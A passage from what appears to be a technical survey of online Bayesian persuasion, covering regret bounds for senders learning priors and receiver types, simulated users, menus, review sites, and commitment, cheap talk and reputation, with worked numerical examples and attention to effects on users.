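|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castiglioni and colleagues, full feedback | Which type comes next | Types | √T | 100 (0.01) | 10,000 (0.0001) |
| Castiglioni and colleagues, partial feedback | Which type comes next | Actions | T^(4/5) | 1,585 (0.16) | 2.5 million (0.025) |
| Bernasconi and colleagues | Which type comes next | Actions | √T | 100 (0.01) | 10,000 (0.0001) |
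| *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* | Prior and preferences | States and actions | √T | 100 (0.01) | 10,000 (0.0001) |
| Zu and colleagues | Prior | States | √T | 100 (0.01) | 10,000 (0.0001) |
| Pan and colleagues | How strongly the receiver reacts | Actions | log log T | 3.7 (0.0004) | 4.7 (0.00000005) |

The benchmark in the first three rows is the best fixed scheme in hindsight, and in the last three it is the best scheme for a sender with full knowledge, so equal figures from the two groups don't mean equal performance.

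In every row of the table, the average loss falls and the total loss rises as the number of rounds grows. At the √T rate, 10,000 times as many rounds cuts the average loss to a hundredth and multiplies the total loss by a hundred. Similarly, the share of users who are tested falls while their number rises. In the block algorithm, the share of rounds used for tests is of the same order as one of the two terms in the regret bound (the other is estimation error). By the table's rough arithmetic, up to 16% of 10,000 users would be test subjects, or about 1,600 people, compared with up to 2.5% of 100 million users, or 2.5 million people. A company that looks at averages may therefore conclude that its experiments have become negligible when they affect the most people.

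The constants can matter more than the rates. For the sender without a clue, even two states and two actions give a multiplier of 136, before including B and the logarithms. The bound guarantees nothing until it falls below T, the loss from failing in every round. That takes about 18,000 rounds with two states and two actions, and about 3 × 10^19 with ten of each.

Four of the six rows share the √T rate. When the sender doesn't know the prior, this rate comes from sampling noise. Telling a state that occurs 50% of the time from one that occurs 51% of the time takes on the order of 10,000 observations, and a difference of δ takes about 1/δ². After T rounds, the sender still can't detect differences smaller than about 1/√T. If a wrong guess loses about that much per round, the total loss is about √T. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* proves its lower bound with two problems whose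 priors differ slightly and in which the receiver's reactions don't help the sender tell them apart. In the last row, the sender already knows the prior and can learn far more quickly, because the receiver's actions give it noise-free information about what it still has to learn.

### Recommendations that are safe under every candidate prior

In Zu and colleagues' model, the sender knows users' preferences but neither side knows the prior. The paper's algorithm, Robustness against Ignorance, repeats four steps:

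1. Estimate the prior by the share of past rounds in which each state occurred.
2. Keep as candidates all priors within a distance ε of the estimate. Distance here is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In round t, ε is √(d/t) × (1 + √(Φ log T)), or 2 if that is smaller, and Φ sets the degree of caution.
3. Rule out every scheme that might recommend an action a user should refuse under at least one candidate. From the rest, choose the scheme that pays the sender most if the estimate is right.
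4. Observe the state, make the recommendation and add the state to the record.

The distance between any two priors is at most 2, so every prior is a candidate at the start. At that point, the only scheme that passes step 3 is to recommend whatever is best for the user in the actual state, which amounts to full disclosure. As the record grows, the set of candidates shrinks and the sender can withhold more information.

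To see what this means for the receiver in the courtroom example, suppose there will be 10,000 cases, Φ is 20, and the record always shows that 30% of defendants were guilty. The judge follows a recommendation to convict if the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The figures are the author's calculation.

| Case number | Lowest candidate for the share who are guilty | Innocent defendants labeled "guilty" (of 70) | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
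|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 7% | 5 | 35 | 95 |
| 5,000 | 15% | 13 | 43 | 87 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 17 | 47 | 83 |
| Prior known | 30% | 30 | 60 | 70 |

For roughly the first 1,180 cases, the prosecutor discloses everything to the judge. Even at the end, he has to allow for the possibility that only 20% of defendants are guilty, so he stays well short of 60 convictions per 100 cases. Over all 10,000 cases, he gets about 1,900 fewer convictions than the 6,000 he could have expected had he known the prior. With 100 million cases, the shortfall is about 400,000 out of 60 million. His average shortfall per case falls from 0.19 to 0.004 convictions, while the total grows about two hundredfold.

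Each of these missing convictions is a case in which the judge correctly acquits an innocent defendant. Only the prosecutor loses from the learning, and the judge gains from the prosecutor's ignorance. Early users get the most information, and later users get less because the sender has learned from the earlier cases. The reverse was true of the test for lenient judges, which was less informative than the usual scheme.

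Zu and colleagues prove that the platform's loss from this caution is at most proportional to ε, with a multiplier that grows if some state is very rare or if some action is best only within a narrow range of beliefs. Since ε shrinks as 1/√t, the total loss over T rounds is at most proportional to √T, apart from the logarithm. They also show that no algorithm can beat the √T rate in general, even if the requirement to make sound recommendations is much weaker. Protecting users therefore doesn't explain why the platform's losses grow at this rate.

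With Φ above 20, the probability that every scheme in the run passes the test under the true prior is at least 1 − 1/√T, or 99% for 10,000 rounds. When they all pass, users who follow the recommendations are safe from the kind of loss suffered by Li and Lin's overoptimistic customer, who paid for requests that mostly failed. This holds even if users don't know the prior, because the sender has checked the recommendations for them.

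This check concerns a recommendation's average result, so following the recommendation can still be a mistake in a particular case. The check also depends on the sender being right about what users want. If the platform wrongly assumes that viewers care only about picture quality, a video can pass under every candidate prior and still waste their time. If the mix of states changes after a long stable period, the candidate priors may not include the new true one. The check also doesn't protect outsiders, such as the innocent defendants, more of whom go to prison as the prosecutor learns.

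Zu and colleagues' requirement also does not entitle users to any information beyond what makes the recommendation worth following. Castiglioni and colleagues end their paper by calling for research on how to protect receivers from "excessive information garbling". The requirement prevents bad recommendations, but it permits garbling, and more of it as the estimate improves. The sender also has to impose the requirement on itself. Zu and colleagues suggest that a platform might do so to protect its reputation, because users may be able to check the quality of a recommendation afterward.

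### Finding out how far a person moves

Pan and colleagues (in a paper from May 2026) study a sender that knows the prior and the receiver's preferences but not how much weight she gives to evidence. She moves only a fraction α of the way from the prior to the posterior that Bayes' rule would give:

belief she acts on = (1 − α) × prior + α × Bayesian posterior

With α = 1 she is a perfect Bayesian, and with α = 0 she ignores every message. Values below 1 are meant to describe people who discount advice from algorithms. α stays the same from round to round, as it might for one returning customer or a stable group of customers.

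In the numerical example, the prior probability of the good state is 0.25, the receiver acts if her belief reaches 0.60, and α is 0.70. She needs a Bayesian posterior of 0.75 to act, rather than the 0.60 that would be enough for a perfect Bayesian, since 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60. The sender can therefore persuade her at most 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 33%, of the time. Full disclosure persuades her only when the state is good, which is 25% of the time. If α were below about 0.47, even proof that the state was good wouldn't persuade her.

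As with the judge's cutoff, a mistake in one direction hurts the sender much more than a mistake in the other. If the sender assumes that α is 0.65, it provides slightly more evidence than necessary, the receiver still acts, and the sender's success rate is just under 32%. If it assumes 0.72, its evidence is slightly too weak and it never succeeds. Pan and colleagues compare this to a shop setting a price for a customer whose limit it doesn't know. The shop loses a few cents if its price is slightly below the limit, but it loses the sale if the price is slightly above.

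Binary search, which Li and Lin's platform uses, does not account for this difference, and many of the midpoints it tests are too bold. It needs about log T tests, and each failed test can lose a whole success, so total regret grows as log T.

The "safe exploration" algorithm starts with the lowest possible α as its guess, which corresponds to full disclosure, and raises the guess by a fixed step each time the receiver acts on the stronger message. When she refuses, it returns to the last guess that worked and squares the step, so a step of 1/2 shrinks to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256 with successive refusals. It keeps each guess until it has sent the stronger message once, because the other message reveals nothing about α.

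The next table shows the algorithm's steps in the example, starting with full disclosure, its safe fallback. The receiver's payoff from acting is the probability of the good state minus 0.60, and her payoff from not acting is zero. The payoffs and the sequence of guesses are the author's calculation.

| Sender's guess at α | Posterior under Bayes' rule | Does she act? | Sender's success rate | Receiver's expected payoff per round |
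|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (full disclosure, the fallback) | 100% | Yes | 25% | 0.10 |
| 0.97 | 61% | No | 0% | 0 |
| 0.72 | 74% | No | 0% | 0 |
| 0.53 | 91% | Yes | 27% | 0.09 |
| 0.59 | 84% | Yes | 30% | 0.07 |
| 0.65 | 79% | Yes | 32% | 0.06 |
| 0.70 (the true value) | 75% | Yes | 33% | 0.05 |

Despite its name, the algorithm opens with two bold guesses that fail, because its first steps are so large. Both sides lose in those rounds. The evidence in the second failed test is good enough to justify acting, but the receiver discounts it and gets nothing. After that, she does well while the sender is cautious, and her payoff shrinks as the sender closes in on the true value. The algorithm then tests 0.72 once more, fails again, and continues with much smaller steps. From the fallback to the final scheme, the sender's success rate rises from 25% to 33% and the receiver's payoff falls from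 0.10 to 0.05, which is still above the zero she would get without any information.

The log log T bound follows from the squaring. If the remaining range for α has length L and the step is L², the sender takes at most about 1/L cautious steps before reaching the end of the range. It loses at most a constant times L on each step, so its total loss from these steps is at most a constant. It loses at most one more success, on average, from the refusal that ends the phase. The loss in each phase is therefore bounded. Because squaring shrinks the range so fast, the number of phases is at most 1 + log₂ log₂ T, rounded up, which is five for 10,000 rounds and six for 100 million. Pan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than order log log T in this problem.

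They extend the upper bound to any finite number of states and actions. Under some regularity conditions, the bound also holds when the prior and both parties' preferences change from round to round, as long as α stays the same. A sender could thus learn how strongly a customer reacts while advising her on one product, then use that knowledge when advising her on the next. If the sender doesn't know the prior either, log log T regret is still possible in the two-state, two-action problem, using a variant that starts with full disclosure. Li and Lin show that in larger problems of this kind, regret must sometimes grow at least as fast as log T.

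Pan and colleagues' guarantee that messages don't leave an underreacting receiver worse off on average holds for every α and every scheme. Before any message, she prefers her default action. After a message, her belief moves only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior, so if another action now looks better to her than the default, it looks better still at the posterior. She may miss good opportunities, but she changes her mind only when the evidence more than justifies it. The argument fails for receivers who overreact, because they can change their minds when the evidence doesn't justify it.

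The proof of this guarantee doesn't depend on the sender's algorithm, but the fast learning rate requires the receiver to apply the same α every time and never refuse by accident. A real customer may refuse because she is busy, and the algorithm would then rule out the true value of α and keep providing more evidence than necessary. The paper leaves noisy responses as an open problem.

She also has to take the best available action in each round without considering later rounds, but a patient receiver in this example would have a good reason to do otherwise. If she refused every message short of proof, the algorithm would estimate α at about 0.47 and settle on full disclosure. She would forgo some profitable actions during the tests but then earn 0.10 per round instead of 0.05. Li and Lin's algorithm guards against this kind of pretense, but safe exploration does not. A user who appears only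 once can't benefit from this strategy, because any better evidence her refusal produces will go to later users.

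## Theory of the sender's knowledge: why persuasion gains value with data on users

Suppose a sender earns money whenever a user acts on its recommendation, and 30% of the things it could recommend are good. Half of the users act if they are at least 40% sure the thing is good. The other half need to be at least 60% sure. The sender knows this mix but can't tell which kind of user it is dealing with.

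The sender's best scheme is the one that suits the skeptical half of users. If "buy" brings users to a posterior of 60%, everyone acts on it, and the sender succeeds 50% of the time (0.3 ÷ 0.6). If "buy" brought them only to 40%, the sender would persuade the low-cutoff users 75% of the time (0.3 ÷ 0.4) and the others never, or 37.5% overall.

If the sender now has data that reveal each user's cutoff, it succeeds 75% of the time with one half of users and 50% with the other, or 62.5% on average. To measure the effect on users, assume that acting is worth the probability that the thing is good minus the user's cutoff, and that not acting is worth nothing. The figures are the author's calculation.

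| | Low-cutoff users act | High-cutoff users act | Overall | Low-cutoff users' expected gain | High-cutoff users' expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can't tell them apart | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sender can | 75% | 50% | 62.5% | 0 | 0 |

Without the data, low-cutoff users got better evidence than they needed because the sender couldn't tell them apart from more demanding people. With the data, it can, so a low-cutoff user now acts on 75 out of 100 possible recommendations instead of 50, and all 25 extra ones are bad. Every user ends up with a payoff of zero, the same as if the sender had said nothing. The receiver gains nothing from the sender in any problem with two actions where the sender always wants the same one and knows the receiver's preferences and beliefs.

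Whether personal data give real AI systems such an advantage is an empirical question, which the randomized trials in a later section address.

### Questions to a simulated user

A sender can learn about a user without testing messages on her. In *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023), the sender first queries a simulator a limited number of times. Each query specifies a signaling scheme and a message, and the simulator returns what this particular user would do if she received that message under that scheme. The sender then commits to the scheme it will actually use, which the user can see. The simulator can represent an experiment on a small share of users, a focus group or a machine-learning model that predicts behavior.

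In the main version of the model, the user chooses between two actions, and users can be ranked from hardest to easiest to persuade. Each answer shows whether the user is above or below some point in this ranking. K answers can therefore sort users into up to 2^K groups, so ten answers can separate up to 1,024 groups.

The choice of questions takes some planning. Suppose that the prior is still 30% and that cutoffs of 40%, 60%, 75% and 90% are equally common. A question "at 50%" asks whether the user would act on a message that made her 50% sure. (These figures, too, are the author's calculation.)

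| Questions | Groups the sender can tell apart | Success rate | Users' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All cutoffs together | 33% | 0.08 |
| One, at 50% | 40% / 60%, 75%, 90% | 44% | 0.04 |
| One, at 70% | 40%, 60% / 75%, 90% | 42% | 0.04 |
| Two, the first at 50% | 40% / 60% / 75%, 90% | 48% | 0.01 |
| Two, the first at 70% | Each cutoff separately | 50% | 0 |

A sender with one question should ask it at 50%. With two, it should start at 70%, although that looks worse at first, because only an even split lets the second question finish the job. Harris and colleagues point out that this is always so with four types and two questions. Their algorithm avoids the trap by planning all the lines in advance:

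1. Sort the possible users by how easily they are persuaded, and round them into about 1/ε groups of similar size. A smaller ε means finer groups and more computation.
2. For every unbroken stretch of groups, work out what the best scheme would earn if the sender knew only that the user was somewhere in that stretch.
3. Combine these values, building up from short stretches to long ones, to find the best set of at most 2^K − 1 dividing lines.
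4. Ask about the middle line, then about the middle of the lines that are still in doubt, and so on.

The result falls short of the best possible success rate by at most a constant times ε. Because the users are ordered, the computation stays manageable as the problem grows, unlike in Castiglioni and colleagues' problem. If questions can divide people in arbitrary ways, as a data broker's categories might, finding the best questions is NP-complete, so no fast general method is expected. With three or more actions, a single answer can separate many kinds of user at once, and the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to be fast.

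Harris and colleagues also consider a sender that can ask unlimited questions, each of which reduces its payoff. In the four-cutoff example, the sender asks nothing if that reduction is more than about a tenth of the value of a success, and identifies every user's cutoff exactly if it is less than about a thirtieth. Ease of simulation therefore matters more than it may seem, because the last questions a sender finds worth asking let it take users' remaining gains.

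However, some users can benefit at some steps as the sender learns more. Suppose that 70% of users have a cutoff of 40%, 15% have 60% and 15% have 75%. A sender without data does best by not trying to persuade the 60% and 75% groups, who gain nothing. Asking one question at 50% lets it identify the users in these two groups, and it starts making recommendations strong enough to persuade the 75% group. The 60% group gets the same recommendations and gains 0.06 per user. A second question, which separates the two groups, eliminates that gain.

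### Language models as simulators

A company could give a language model a user's past conversations and ask what she would do after a given message. It could then test messages without using up a real person's decision each time. This would spare users the poor messages that some of the algorithms in the previous section send while exploring, but users would also lose the good information that a cautious sender provides while still unsure. A user who refuses weak evidence to look skeptical wouldn't affect a simulated test directly, though she could still mislead a simulator that learns from her past refusals.

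In the opening example, the simulator helps the sender only if it imitates the individual user. A simulator that reproduced the population's mix of answers would show only that half of users have a low cutoff, which the sender already knows. Harris and colleagues assume in their basic model that the simulator has perfect access to the user's type, the assumption that a language model is least likely to meet. The laboratory games can test how well current models imitate human receivers.

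The theory allows for errors in the simulator. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the simulated user is close to the real one, meaning that no more than a share δ of the population falls between them in the order of persuadability. The sender can then treat every user as slightly more skeptical than the simulator indicates. Its success rate is roughly (1 − γ) times the best rate with a perfect simulator, minus a constant times δ. Small errors therefore reduce its success rate only a little, and the sender's caution gives users slightly better evidence.

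Large errors divide the damage less evenly, because users can still lose a lot while the sender gains very little. In the two-cutoff example, suppose the simulator puts a user in the correct half with probability q. By the author's calculation, the sender should ignore it unless q is above two thirds. Above that, the success rate is 25% + 37.5% × q. At q = 0.8 the rate is 55%, only two fifths of the way from 50% with no simulator to 62.5% with a perfect one. But four fifths of low-cutoff users now get the weaker evidence, so as a group they lose four fifths of their gain.

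In Harris and colleagues' model, it doesn't matter whether the user knows that the sender has consulted a simulator, because she can see the resulting scheme and judge its messages accordingly. Someone talking to a deployed assistant can see neither the simulator query nor the scheme. If the assistant has classified her as easy to persuade, she may take "buy" to be as strong a sign as it is for users who are harder to persuade.

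### What ignorance can cost a sender

In the opening example, ignorance lowered the sender's success rate by 12.5 percentage points. In *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021) asked how large this loss can get when the sender has only one interaction and so cannot learn. The sender knows the prior, but an adversary chooses the user preferences that are worst for the sender. Regret is the gap between the sender's success rate and the rate it could have achieved with a scheme tailored to that user.

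If there are two states and the sender knows nothing about what the user wants, the regret is exactly one half, whatever the prior. With n states it is at least 1 − 2/√n, or 0.8 for 100 states and 0.98 for 10,000. The proof uses a case where acting is mildly bad for the user in most states. Among the remaining states, about √n in number, one is excellent and the others are disastrous. An informed sender uses the same message for the excellent state and the mildly bad ones, warns of the disasters, and persuades the user nearly every time. A sender that doesn't know the user's preferences can't tell which state is excellent, so almost any message it sends either leaves open a disaster or excludes the one state that would make acting worthwhile.

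The sender can do much better if it knows how the user ranks the states, even if it doesn't know how much she cares about the differences. It can then keep its regret to 1/e, or about 0.37, however many states there are. If the best state has a prior probability μ above 1/e, the regret falls further, to −μ ln μ. A seller typically knows the user's ranking, since everyone prefers a product that works to one that doesn't.

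The sender achieves this by choosing at random how strong its evidence will be. With a prior of 30%, it draws a number r between 0.37 and 1, with smaller values more likely (the density is 1/r), and recommends acting in a share r of all cases. The user sees r, so a recommendation is strong evidence when r is low and weak evidence when r is high. If an informed sender could persuade this user a share R of the time, she acts on a recommendation when r is at most R, and the uninformed sender's success rate is R − 0.37. With a cutoff of 40%, the sender succeeds 38% of the time, compared with 75% for an informed sender. With a cutoff of 60%, the figures are 13% and 50%. A user with a cutoff above about 82% never acts. Always aiming for a posterior of 60% would do better with both groups in the opening example, but it would fall nearly 50 points short of the informed sender with a user whose cutoff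 was 61%.

Even when the sender's loss in percentage points is capped, it can end up with a small fraction of what it might have had, as the figures for the more skeptical user suggest. Babichenko and colleagues show that the largest fraction it can guarantee is 1/(1 + ln(1/μ)), where μ is the prior probability of the best state. This fraction is 45% when μ is 30% and 18% when μ is 1%, and it keeps falling as the best state gets rarer.

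Users also have to share the ranking. When a product has several qualities and users weigh them differently, the sender may know that more of each is better and still not know which product a given user would prefer. If the qualities are independent, the sender can keep its regret to 1 − 2^(−k) for k qualities, or 0.75 for two. If they are not, the regret can approach 1 even with two, because products that are strong in one quality may be weak in the other, and the sender then can't infer which one a user prefers from knowing that more is better.

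These are worst-case results, and any company with customers knows more than the theorem assumes. Still, they suggest that data on individuals help a persuader more when people disagree about what counts as a good answer, as they do about films, careers and politics, than when the question is whether a gadget works.

### Letting users pick the scheme

The sender can also learn the user's type from the user. In the version of online persuasion that Bernasconi and colleagues call type reporting, the sender offers a menu of signaling schemes, one for each type, and the user picks the one that is best for her. For example, an assistant might offer one mode in which it recommends something only when it is nearly certain and another in which it passes on its best guesses. If the sender designs the menu so that each type prefers the scheme meant for it, the user's choice reveals her type.

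This gives the sender full feedback in every round. With m types, its total regret over T rounds is at most √(mT), measured against the best fixed menu. For two types and 10,000 rounds, that is at most 141 lost successes. For a sender who learns only from actions, the bound computed with the same paper's explicit constants exceeds 10,000, so it is still too loose to be informative over that many rounds.

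But each scheme on a menu has to attract the users it is meant for. If the sender in the opening example offered a 40% scheme and a 60% scheme, the low-cutoff users would all take the 60% one, because it is worth 0.10 to them and the 40% one is worth zero. To prevent this, the sender would have to offer them an alternative worth at least 0.10. By the author's calculation, no menu in this example succeeds more than 50% of the time, so the sender can do no better than offer everyone the single scheme it would use if it couldn't ask.

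A low-cutoff user therefore keeps her gain of 0.10 if the sender has to ask for her type, but loses it if the sender works out her type from data. Being asked protects her only if the sender uses her answer solely as the menu promised. In Bernasconi and colleagues' model, users choose whatever is best for them in the current round. But a returning user whose choice went into a profile would have reason to hide her type, because the sender could use the profile to offer her weaker evidence next time.

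### Knowledge from earlier tasks

The algorithms discussed so far start from scratch with every new problem, but a company already knows something about its next product or group of users because they usually resemble earlier ones. *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (Turna, Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) studies a sender that faces a long series of persuasion tasks, each lasting many rounds. After each task, the sender works out which strategy would have been best. It starts the next task from the average of these best strategies, and it decides how quickly to adjust based on how far its earlier starting points were from them.

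With full feedback and very many tasks, the average regret per task is at most of order √(nV), where n is the number of rounds in a task and V measures how widely the best solutions vary between tasks. If the tasks are all alike, V is zero and the sender starts each new task close to the best solution. If the tasks have nothing in common, the bound is the usual √n.

When the sender sees only users' actions, similar gains are possible in principle but would take a very large number of tasks. For one simple form of the problem, Turna and colleagues show that the regret per task can stop growing with the number of rounds if the tasks are similar enough. Their bound also contains a term of order Kn²/T^(1/4) for K user types, n rounds per task and T tasks. With two types and 100 rounds per task, and ignoring constants, this term stays above 100, the most a sender could lose in a task, until the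 sender has completed 1.6 billion tasks. The result shows that experience can carry over between tasks, but it doesn't show that any existing platform has enough experience to benefit.

They also consider a setting in which each recommendation changes the situation that the next user faces. The sender estimates each unknown quantity, such as the chance that a product is good, by taking a weighted average of its mean in the new task and its mean in earlier tasks. After n observations in the new task, the new data get a weight of n/(n + κ) and the earlier tasks get the rest, where κ is the noise variance of a single observation divided by the variance of the quantity across tasks. For a yes-or-no observation, the noise variance is at most 0.25. If the true rate typically differs by 5 percentage points from task to task, κ is at most 100, so the earlier tasks count for as much as 100 new observations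 at most. If it differs by 25 points, they count for as much as four at most.

Such a head start could shorten the period in which a sender's ignorance benefits newcomers. In the previous section's example of Zu and colleagues' algorithm, the prosecutor disclosed everything for more than a thousand cases because he hadn't yet ruled out unfavorable priors. A prosecutor who trusted his experience from other courts could skip most of that disclosure. But he would lose the guarantee that his recommendations are sound, since this court might differ from the others.

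### When users have another source

Real users can look things up, but in most of these models they learn about the state only from the sender. In a July 2026 paper, Vurankaya and Topcu consider a platform whose customers also consult the same review site. The platform knows the prior, the customers' preferences and how many verdicts the site can give, but not how reliable the site is or what a particular customer read there.

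Suppose that 30% of products are good and that customers buy a product if they are at least 50% sure it is good. A site labels each product good or bad and is right 80% of the time. A customer's payoff from buying is the probability that the product is good minus 0.5. The author calculated the figures in the table.

| Situation | Customers who buy | Customer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Platform only | 60% | 0 |
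| Review site only | 38% | 0.05 |
| Both, and the platform doesn't allow for the site | 30% | 0.09 |
| Both, and the platform knows how the site works | 43% | 0.05 |
| Both, and the platform also sees each customer's review | 50% | 0.05 |

A platform that doesn't know about the review site keeps using the message "buy" to bring customers' confidence in the product to 50%. Half of them then read a bad review and don't buy. The platform would sell more if it said nothing, but its customers do well because they combine two real pieces of evidence, the message and the review.

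Vurankaya and Topcu's algorithm learns how the site works from purchases alone. The platform picks a posterior, induces it many times, records what share of customers buy when the product is good and when it is bad, and then repeats this for other posteriors. In the example, nobody buys if the platform leaves customers less than 20% sure that the product is good. From 20% to 80%, those who read a good review buy, and from 80% upward everyone does. The platform can infer how strong each kind of review is from where these two jumps in purchases occur, and how often customers see it from the size of the jumps. With more states and more kinds of review, the number of possible patterns of behavior grows exponentially, but the algorithm only has to find the jumps along one well-chosen line of posteriors, which it can do by binary search. It then picks a scheme with a small safety margin and keeps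 using it.

Total regret is of order T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 lost sales in 10,000 rounds, ten times the loss at the √T rate, and a million in 100 million rounds, a hundred times the loss. The extra loss arises because every point on the line requires a new sample of customers, and some combinations of state and message are rare. Vurankaya and Topcu don't know whether a better algorithm could close the gap. Their algorithm also takes exponential time to compute the final scheme, though this requires no more customers.

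Outside sources protect users, but users lose part of that protection as the platform learns about those sources. In the example, customers gain 0.09 while the platform is ignorant of the review site and 0.05 once it understands the site. The 0.04 they lose came from the platform's ignorance. The remaining 0.05 is the value of the review site by itself, and no scheme can push a rational customer below it, since she can always ignore the platform and rely on the review. This holds even if the platform sees what each customer has read, as a good simulator might allow, although the platform then sells more.

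This floor holds only if the site is independent of the platform. Vurankaya and Topcu assume that the site's reliability never changes and that, for a product of given quality, its verdict does not depend on the platform's message. A platform that could plant reviews would violate the second assumption. If the site often changed its methods, its reliability would no longer be fixed, but this would help the customer because the platform would continue to incur losses while relearning how the site works.

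## Theory of commitment: what a sender must be unable to change

All the schemes described so far work only because the sender cannot depart from them after seeing the state. For example, a prosecutor who could choose each label afterward would label every file "guilty".

A judge who foresees this stays at her prior of 30% and acquits everyone, so the prosecutor's convictions fall from 60 per 100 cases to zero. He can't get the 30 convictions that full disclosure would bring either, because he would be just as tempted to break a promise to disclose everything. The judge is still right in 70 cases out of 100, as she was under his best scheme, so only the prosecutor is worse off.

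### When cheap talk works

Cheap talk, in which nothing binds the sender, can still carry information if the two parties' interests are close enough. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that the sender divides the range of possible states into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true state. Suppose an adviser knows how much a client should spend. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the adviser would like the client to spend 0.1 more than that. If each party's loss is the square of the distance from their ideal, as in a standard version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, the adviser can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3" (this report's calculation). The client then spends 0.15 or 0.65. When the right amount is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. He therefore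 prefers 0.15 when the right amount is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so he has no reason to misreport. If he wanted the client to spend 0.25 too much, nothing he said about the right amount would be credible.

The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study senders like him, whose payoff depends only on the receiver's action. Every message such a sender uses must give it the same payoff, since otherwise it would send only the one with the higher payoff. In the picture of a string stretched over the sender's payoff graph, the string must therefore be horizontal. No horizontal string gives the prosecutor a payoff above zero at a prior of 30%, so cheap talk does not help him.

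In one example, a think tank gains from advising a lawmaker even though it cannot commit to how it will advise her. She can adopt reform 1, reform 2 or neither. One reform is good, each is equally likely to be the good one, and she adopts a reform only if she is at least 75% sure it is good. The think tank earns 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and nothing from the status quo. It recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it isn't. This recommendation makes the lawmaker exactly 75% sure, and she follows it half the time. Otherwise the think tank recommends reform 1, and she always follows that recommendation. Both recommendations are worth 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to give one in place of the other. It gains this credibility by making the recommendation it prefers less persuasive. With commitment it could have earned 5/3, by the author's calculation.

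Lipnowski and Ravid also consider a seller who earns the same from each of several products and can therefore credibly tell a buyer which is best. A shopping assistant with a flat commission could do the same without any commitment, but if one item paid more, recommending it would be weaker evidence that it was best.

### A rule that holds most of the time

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies the cases between a binding rule and cheap talk. The sender announces a rule, and with probability χ the message follows it. Otherwise, the sender looks at the state and sends whatever message it likes. The receiver knows χ but can't tell whether a particular message came from the rule or from the sender's free choice.

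When the prosecutor is free to choose, he writes "guilty" on every file. Whatever rule he announces, 70 × (1 − χ) innocent defendants therefore get that label. The judge convicts only if at most 30 innocent defendants share the label with the 30 guilty ones, so persuasion requires

70 × (1 − χ) ≤ 30, or χ ≥ 4/7

When χ is above 4/7 (about 57%), the prosecutor can offset his own tampering by announcing a stricter rule. If the rule labels a share s of innocent defendants "guilty", he needs χs + (1 − χ) = 3/7, which gives s = 1 − 4/(7χ). At χ = 4/7, s is zero, so he has to announce full disclosure. Below 4/7, the judge acquits everyone even if the prosecutor announces full disclosure.

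| Credibility χ | Innocent defendants labeled "guilty" under the rule | Labeled "guilty" when he is free to choose | Posterior after "guilty" | Convictions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 50% | 60 |
| 80% | 16 | 14 | 50% | 60 |
| 57% (4/7) | 0 | 30 | 50% | 60 |
| 50% | 0 | 35 | 46% | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 70 | 30% | 0 |

A prosecutor can ignore his rule in three cases out of seven without losing any of the benefit of committing to it, but he loses all of that benefit if he ignores the rule slightly more often. Lipnowski and colleagues call this a collapse of trust and prove that it occurs, at some prior and some level of credibility, whenever commitment benefits the sender. It rarely occurs right at full credibility, so the theory's results usually still hold when the sender occasionally breaks the rule.

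How often the sender's commitment can fail before persuasion stops working depends on the receiver. The strict judge with a 75% cutoff tolerates only 10 innocent defendants in the "guilty" group, so χ must be at least 6/7, or about 86%. People who demand strong evidence before acting on advice will therefore stop listening to an unreliable adviser sooner.

Some receivers gain as χ falls, although the judge does not. In another example from the same paper, a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. With a fully independent bank, she chooses a vague report that leaves the firm's expected profit at 1/4, the same as with no report. If she can interfere a third of the time, the firm will make a large investment only if the official report is completely frank, so she orders a frank one and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. The prosecutor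 cannot become franker in a way that helps the judge, because every defendant he labels "innocent" is already innocent.

### Reputation and the records it needs

A sender without a binding rule may still keep its word to protect its reputation. In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2017) ask when this works as well as commitment. A seller meets a new customer in each period. One product in three is good, and customers buy if they are at least 50% sure of getting a good one. A seller who could commit would recommend every good product and half of the bad ones, and would sell two thirds of the time. If he can't commit, his only reason to be honest is that customers leave public reviews, and later customers may ignore him for a while after a bad review.

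Suppose everyone can see the full history and reviews are always right. Customers will believe a recommendation only if lying would lose the seller at least as much in future sales as it gains him now. Recommending bad products therefore gains him nothing on balance, and however patient he is, he averages at most one sale in three, the same as if he told the truth. The same reasoning limits the prosecutor to 30 convictions per 100 cases. If reviews are right only 80% of the time, customers sometimes punish the seller for an honest recommendation, and his average falls to one sale in four.

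Best and Quigley prove that, in almost all cases, reputation with a full record gives a patient sender the whole commitment payoff only if receivers learn the state perfectly afterward and the best rule involves no randomness. The prosecutor's rule fails the second condition because it labels some innocent defendants "guilty" at random. When a man labeled "guilty" turns out to be innocent, nobody can tell whether he was one of the 30 the rule permits or an extra.

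They offer two remedies. In the first, the seller looks at a coin hidden under a cup before he speaks, and recommends a bad product only if the coin shows heads. After deciding, the customer uncovers the coin and reports how it landed in her review, so later customers can see whether he followed the rule. If the reviews are accurate, this restores the full commitment payoff. A software company could do the same with random numbers that it seals in advance and publishes later.

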